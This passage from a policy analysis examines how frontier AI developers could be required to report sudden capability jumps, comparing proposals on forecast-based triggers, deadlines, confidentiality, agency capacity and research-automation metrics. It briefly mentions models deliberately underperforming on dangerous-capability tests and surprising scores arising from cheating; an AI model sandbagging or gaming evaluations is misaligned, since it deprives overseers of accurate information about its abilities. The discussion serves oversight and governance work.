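The forecast also gives a rough idea of the size of the jump. The forecast rise from 40% to 55% would have multiplied the odds of success by 1.8, while the actual rise multiplied them by 4.3. At the forecast pace, the actual rise would have taken a little over 14 months instead of six, so the model is about eight months ahead of the developer's expectations. With only 200 tasks, chance could account for about six percentage points either way, so the true success rate could be close to the 68% limit. The regulator would have good reason to ask for another test with fresh tasks.

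False alarms should be manageable. If 20 models a year pass the first stage and each takes three tests, correctly set limits will produce about three false alarms a year. The forecasts would be useful even without a report. If several developers expect a sharp rise in the same skill, the regulator can start preparing before any of them has finished training.

This design depends on honest forecasts. If the developer had set its upper limit at 80%, it would not have had to report. A company that trains only a few large models a year may not produce enough results to prove that its limits are too high. The regulator could also calculate its own limit from all developers' past results and use whichever limit is lower. A company would then have to report some results that it had expected but outsiders had not.

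### Jumps that the two-stage rule would miss

Some models would never reach the second stage, such as a distilled student trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. A company-wide spending threshold would cover the student if its developer spent enough overall. Lawmakers would need a separate rule for specialised biological models. They could also let the regulator designate individual models, as the European Commission can, to cover small companies with an unusually good algorithm.

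Other jumps would go unnoticed at both stages. A model might gain a dangerous skill that none of the tests covers, or deliberately do badly on a test that covers it. A gradual acceleration could also go unnoticed as developers raised their forecasts, unless the regulator kept an older baseline for comparison.

The rule would also miss improvements made after the final test. Suppose the developer forecasts 55% on the hacking test and the model scores 57%, so nobody has to report anything. Two months later, a customer gives the model better tools and lets it work ten times as long on each task, and it solves 80%. The rule could require the developer to repeat the tests whenever it changes the tools or computation it offers, and every few months regardless. But if the developer has published the model's weights, customers can make these changes on their own computers, and the developer may never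 find out.

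## Should a jump be reported immediately?

The two-stage rule identifies which results a developer would have to report, but not how soon. Since 2024, researchers, companies and advocacy groups have proposed faster or fuller reporting. Most want governments to learn about dangerous capabilities before a model's release, but few propose a deadline.

### The proposals

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the compute and training methods. Developers would share evidence of dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses with governments, independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive this information only if it also contributed some. Kolt and colleagues leave the timing open. A deadline could be a set number of days before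 or after release, or it could depend on a capability threshold, which they think may be harder to define.

The same year, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called on developers to disclose major new capabilities promptly instead of surprising the public at release. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a comment on a planned federal AI strategy, suggests requiring developers to notify the government when a training run passes a set level of compute or capability, but gives no deadline.

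Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, ask for speed most directly. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they recommended that developers "rapidly disclose" to their home governments any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of AI-accelerated research. This includes risks from models that only the developer's own staff use. Developers should be ready to do this by the time AI agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Clymer and colleagues define that point by four conditions:

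- The agents could bring about the improvement quickly, for example within a year.
- The resulting AI could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- The improvement would take less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training.
- It would need help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

Yet Clymer and colleagues decline to propose a metric for this threshold. A developer can notice that progress has levelled off, but it may not know whether a gentle upward trend will last. They think the evidence needed to predict this is hard to specify in advance, and they call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". A legislature would therefore have to decide how to measure this threshold before using it in a reporting rule.

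OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) relies mostly on regular checks. Developers would report critical safety incidents involving deployed models, and CAISI would eventually test the most capable models before their public release. Outside assessors would also periodically examine powerful internal models and any progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. A developer could use a model like the one in the hypothetical January example for four months without telling anyone, unless an assessment took place in that time.

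The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants companies to publish statistics on research automation voluntarily but wants Congress to require incident reports. It thinks two current bills would do this effectively. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and to say whether it arose from internal use. The House bill of 25 June has a seven-day deadline. It also covers internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research, so a company could have to report such a model before anything had gone wrong.

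The closest proposal to a change trigger is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would require developers to report quarterly on how far they have automated their AI research, and to send an extra notice within four business days of discovering a material change. The proposal is modeled on US securities law, under which companies file quarterly accounts and report major events in between. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. But a developer that made a jump through human ingenuity, without any change in automation, would not have to send the extra notice.

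DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that ARI's plan appeared while the Super Intelligence Force was working out the government's relationship with developers. Reuters' *Le groupe de travail américain sur l'IA trace la voie* reports that the process Emil Michael is designing for the Force covers early warnings and routine notices about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems. The named examples are all events, so a harmless jump would be covered only if the Force counted it among the "other problems".

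| Proposal | Urgent notice | Regular reports | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Timing left open | Timing left open | Governments, with risk information also going to developers and experts |
| Kokotajlo and Ball | Major new capabilities, promptly | Not the focus | The public |
| METR | Runs above a threshold, no deadline | Data on research automation | US government |
| Clymer and colleagues | Catastrophic risks, "rapidly" | Continuous testing of internal models, as one option | Home government |
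| OpenAI | Incidents with deployed models, no deadline | Periodic assessments and measurements | CAISI for assessments |
| IFP | Incidents, under bills with deadlines of 72 hours or seven days | Voluntary statistics | The public for statistics, Commerce for incidents |
| ARI | Material change in research automation, four business days | Quarterly | Federal regulator, in confidence |

### How much would a faster report help?

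How much it helps to report a jump a few days sooner depends on what the recipient can do in those days. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that its new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and plans to release the model on 1 May. The software's makers need 45 days to fix the flaws, and the government warns them on the day it receives the developer's report.

| Reporting rule | Government hears by | Days left before release | Enough time? |
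|---|---|---|---|
| Within 72 hours | 4 March | 58 | Yes |
| Within 15 days | 16 March | 46 | Yes, barely |
| Quarterly, due 30 days after the quarter ends | 30 April | 1 | No |
| At release | 1 May | 0 | No |

In this case, the choice between a quarterly report and a special notice matters far more than the choice between a three-day deadline and a 15-day one. If the developer planned to release the model after only 30 days, neither deadline would leave the software makers enough time, but the shorter one would give them 12 more days to fix the worst flaws.

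The risk of theft is a better reason to report a jump immediately. A model that can break into networks may be a target for spies and criminals from the day it exists, even if it hasn't been released. METR thought that developers might not be able to protect their models against hostile states without federal help, and the government can't help protect a model it doesn't know about.

A report at release also comes too late for any risk that arises while employees are using the model. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues noted that the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track internal models. If an internal model speeds up research, the developer may have started training its successor by the time officials see the first model.

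Quarterly reports become less useful as progress speeds up. If each report is due 30 days after the quarter ends, the government learns of a change one to four months after it happens, or about two and a half months on average. If progress is twice as fast as before, that average delay covers what used to be five months of progress, and if it is five times as fast, more than a year. A notice due within four business days normally arrives within six days of discovery, which covers about a month of progress at five times the old pace.

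That comparison supports urgent notices only when there is something definite to discover. A gradual acceleration, unlike a test score, has no specific date. Anthropic took months to decide whether the speed of its research had doubled, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have made the evidence clearer. A legislature would therefore do better to require prompt notice of abrupt results and regular measurements of slower changes.

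### False alarms, leaks and trade secrets

A short deadline leaves little time for checking. A surprising score may come from cheating or a faulty test, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. Suppose developers see nine surprising results a year, and three turn out to be scoring errors that take a week to find. A 72-hour deadline would produce nine notices, while a 15-day deadline would produce six because the errors would be found first. The three unnecessary notices do little harm if the agency only has to read a correction, but serious harm if each one causes a public scare or stops a training run. The first notice should therefore be confidential and have few automatic consequences.

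Confidential notices can still leak, and competitors may try harder to build something once they know it is possible. Kolt and colleagues would omit the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data from a report on a hazardous use. They would also let developers share some information anonymously, though they concede that readers may be able to guess the source. Readers would often guess correctly because there are so few frontier developers.

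Their rule that contributors receive information in return gives developers a reason to take part, but it is risky in the case of a jump. A company that contributed routine safety reports could receive early evidence of a rival's breakthrough. Kolt and colleagues raise the possibility of informing recipients at different times. A government could then tell its own security experts first, and other developers only when they need to check their models for the same danger.

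IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical worries manageable. It argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical metrics, so publishing them would help nobody catch up. The argument is persuasive for industry-wide statistics but less so for a jump, which may result from something only one company knows. IFP makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched.

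ARI would instead keep the detailed filings confidential, exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests and publish summaries of only the safety and oversight section. But outsiders can't correct mistakes in filings they never see. ARI would partly make up for this by publishing annual reports that combine the companies' figures.

### Unclear definitions and weak agencies

Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined OpenAI's plan *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* in a paper of the same name. She objects that many of the plan's duties depend on terms OpenAI did not define, such as "severe risk", and on ways of measuring recursive self-improvement that don't exist yet. In her view, nobody can be required to monitor something that the field cannot define.

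Khan compares the proposed incident reports with an unfinished American rule on reporting cyberattacks. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 to make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 72 hours, but it left officials to define the reportable attacks in a later rule. Khan says the definition was still unsettled in June 2026. She expects similar disputes over the terms "critical safety incident" and "dangerous model behavior."

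A trigger based on forecasts avoids part of this problem. Officials would only have to check whether a score on a named test exceeded the limit the developer had filed, without defining a dangerous degree of self-improvement. They would still have to choose the tests, and Khan warns that whoever designs the measurements effectively decides what counts as dangerous. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the tests with the companies. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but she wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them.

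Congress could also prevent another four-year wait by writing a provisional trigger into the law that applies until an agency adopts a better one. Even a crude trigger would give the agency some reports to learn from. But the provisional trigger could become permanent, as the cash limit of 1972 did.

An agency that receives a clear notice may still be unable to act on it. Khan doubts that CAISI has the capacity for its proposed role. A House draft implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year, and she thinks the main difficulties would be paying experts enough to leave industry and building secure facilities for classified work. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the testing deadline, so CAISI's testing would restrain developers least when it was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission to release.

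The number of notices, at least, should be manageable. If five developers each sent four notices a year and four specialists spent two weeks on each notice, the work would take three to four full-time staff. IFP has recommended a staff of 184 for CAISI. But IFP describes a worrying scenario in which jumps as large as Claude Mythos's in cybersecurity happen weekly or even daily. If all five developers sent weekly notices, the same work would take about 45 people, and the agency would have to read each notice before the next one made it obsolete.

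Clymer and colleagues think governments may also need new legal powers to intervene quickly when safety clearly requires it. ARI proposes letting senior officials temporarily halt development, internal use or release. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A high test score alone probably wouldn't meet that standard. Only Congress could grant such a power. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that the threat from automated AI research is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

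Even without new powers, an agency could help the developer protect its model or ask software makers to fix flaws. A lack of emergency powers is therefore a weaker objection to early notice than a lack of people who can understand the notice.

### Would developers test less?

Kolt and colleagues warn that developers may avoid rigorous tests if they have to disclose the results, especially if a report could later help someone sue them. They suggest protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system.

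Such protection should not excuse a developer that reports a dangerous capability and then causes harm by releasing the model carelessly. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", and ARI would give developers no immunity for obeying the law. But ARI would bar penalties for a truthful disclosure alone and protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith. It would penalize only knowingly false statements and missing records. This would remove much of the legal risk of reporting while leaving developers responsible for what they do afterwards.

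Legal protection doesn't remove the commercial risk. A developer may still fear that a notice will delay its release while competitors go ahead. For a voluntary system, Kolt and colleagues suggest a form of bond that each developer pays in advance and gets back gradually if it takes part in good faith. In a mandatory system, the law could require all frontier developers to run the same tests at the same stages of development. Skipping a required test to avoid bad news would be easier to detect than choosing not to run an optional one, but outside testers would still have to check for half-hearted testing.

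### What the duty has to specify

Khan says an incident-reporting duty needs a defined threshold, a reporting clock, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. A duty to report jumps would also have to specify when a jump counts as discovered, who decides and what follows.

ARI's plan gives two different starting points for the four business days. In the text, they start when a material change is discovered, but in the summary table they start when the change happens. If automation rose sharply on Monday 1 March 2027 and the staff noticed two weeks later, the notice would be due on 19 March according to the text, but on 5 March according to the table, ten days before the staff noticed the change.

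For a test result, the law could count the reporting deadline from when the scoring software first records a value above the filed limit. An auditor could check the date in the software's log, and a slow review wouldn't postpone the notice. The developer would also have to score required tests by a fixed date, because otherwise it could delay discovery by leaving the answers unscored.

With a numerical trigger, nobody has to decide whether a result is alarming enough to report. The head of testing could send the notice, and executives could add their doubts but not block it. Judgement is harder to avoid when a model shows an important skill that no test covers. The law could then require a notice once the responsible staff have reasonable grounds to believe the skill is new and dangerous. ARI would also require government examiners to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that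 the existing rules don't address, so a warning would not depend entirely on the company.

A single office should receive the first notice. Kolt and colleagues want recipients to have good information security, technical expertise, legal authority and independence, and they suggest that specialised cyber and biosecurity agencies may be the best recipients in their own fields. But a developer facing an unfamiliar danger may not know which field it belongs to. IFP proposes that CAISI serve as the central hub, which would solve this problem if CAISI quickly passed each notice to the relevant agencies and recorded who had seen it.

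The law should also give the agency deadlines, because a deadline for developers alone would not guarantee a quick response. In the EcoHealth case, NIH took almost 22 months to follow up on a missing report. CAISI could, for example, have one day to acknowledge a notice, three days to decide whether to ask for another test, and 30 days to close the case or explain why it remains open. Any warning to network operators could go out earlier.

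The consequences of a report should become heavier only as the evidence improves. Otherwise, developers would have the same reason EcoHealth had to interpret a surprising result as harmless. An unconfirmed result could lead only to checks, while a confirmed danger could justify restrictions on internal use or release.

### A sample notice

In the hacking test from the two-stage rule, the new model scored 74% against a filed limit of 68%. Suppose this result appears on Tuesday 1 June 2027, and the law requires a short notice within 72 hours and a fuller report within 15 days.

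| | First notice, 3 June | Fuller report, 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 74% on 200 tasks, above the filed limit of 68% | 73% on 400 fresh tasks, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 77% |
| Comparison | Previous model scored 40% six months earlier | Previous model also scored 40% on the fresh tasks |
| Size of the jump | Not yet estimated | About eight months ahead of the forecast |
| Conditions | Same tools and number of attempts as in the forecast | Complete settings and records, available to CAISI |
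| Checks | No obvious scoring error, review continuing | Reviewers read 60 successful attempts and found no cheating |
| Likely cause | Unknown | Probably a change in reinforcement learning, described in a restricted annex |
| Current use | 40 employees have access, no outside users | Access cut to 12 people who work on testing and security |
| Security | Weights held on one restricted cluster | No sign of theft, outside review under way |
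| Release | Planned for 1 August | Postponed until the makers of three affected products have fixed the flaws |
| Request to CAISI | A call within a day and a secure way to send files | A repeat test and help in contacting the software makers |
| Contact | Named officer, available day and night | Same officer and the head of testing |

The first notice fits on a page and would take perhaps an hour to write, because it contains only what the developer already knows. The developer can list the cause of the jump as "unknown" on 3 June, since finding the cause could take weeks and CAISI can start arranging its own test without knowing it.

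The fuller report gives the new test's score separately instead of averaging it with the first. The developer repeated the test because the first score was high, and luck may have raised it. Any such luck would also raise the average, so the 73% from fresh tasks is the fairer estimate. Its whole interval is above the 68% limit, unlike that of the first score.

If the model had solved only 60% of the fresh tasks, the developer would have sent a correction, and CAISI could probably have closed the case after looking at the records. The false alarm would have taken a few days' work. Keeping the first notice on file would still have been useful, because frequent corrections may mean that a developer's test is poor, and a complete lack of them may mean that it checks its results too long before reporting them.

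The restricted annex lets CAISI judge whether other developers could soon make the same jump. Most recipients don't need it. A hospital or software maker needs to know which products are vulnerable and how to fix them, but has no use for the method used to train the model.

### Regular metrics of research automation

An alternative is to measure regularly how much of a developer's research is done by AI. If automation accelerates progress, these figures could rise before the resulting models appear.

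| Metric | Proposed by | Can an outsider check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending on compute compared with labour | METR | Yes, from accounts | Chip prices and salaries also affect it |
| Share of compute used for autonomous work | ARI | Largely, from computer logs | Companies may define "autonomous" differently |
| Share of autonomous outputs that people examine | ARI | Yes, from review records | A quick glance can count as a review |
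| Compute for AI-designed and human-designed experiments | IFP | Partly | People and AI may design an experiment together |
| Gap between internal and public models | IFP | Yes, with access to both | Doesn't reveal the cause of the gap |
| Work done by AI, in equivalent researcher hours | ARI, as a supplement | Hardly | The developer has to estimate it |

METR's ratio is the simplest. A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on research staff has a ratio of 4. If compute spending rises to $12 billion the next year and staff spending stays at $2 billion, the ratio rises to 6. The rise is worth investigating because it could mean that AI agents are doing more of the research, but it could also mean only that the company paid for a larger training run.

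Metrics of human oversight can also be misleading if a company reports only one. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes to a company's code each week and employees review 200, or 20%. A year later, the agents make 10,000 changes a week and employees review 400. They review twice as many changes as before, but the share they review has fallen to 4%. ARI would therefore also ask whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge the work, and whether they can and do intervene before the work enters the company's wider research.

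Clymer and colleagues mention controlled trials as another way to measure how much AI agents help employees. A company could randomly assign similar tasks to staff with and without the newest model, then compare the results. This would be better evidence than asking employees how productive they feel, but it would take staff away from their normal work. The company might also have replaced the model by the end of a three-month trial.

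More automation doesn't necessarily produce faster progress. IFP points out that even fully automated research might only keep the current trend going, and that data shortages could slow progress. A small team could also make a jump through one good idea, without any change in automation metrics. A regulator that watched only automation metrics would miss some jumps and expect others that never happened.

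IFP and ARI disagree about whether to make the metrics compulsory. IFP prefers voluntary publication because independent researchers could analyse the figures and build forecasts from them. ARI wants mandatory, uniform and mostly confidential reports because companies have an incentive to keep this information private. A voluntary system is easier to start, but a company could change its definitions or stop publishing just as its figures became alarming. A legislature could combine the two by requiring a few auditable numbers every quarter and leaving the rest voluntary.

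Quarterly figures would also make it easier to define which changes require an urgent notice. If a developer had reported that 10%, 12% and 13% of its research compute went to autonomous work in three successive quarters, a rise to 30% within a month would clearly be a material change. Without the earlier filings, the developer and the regulator would first have to agree on what had been normal.
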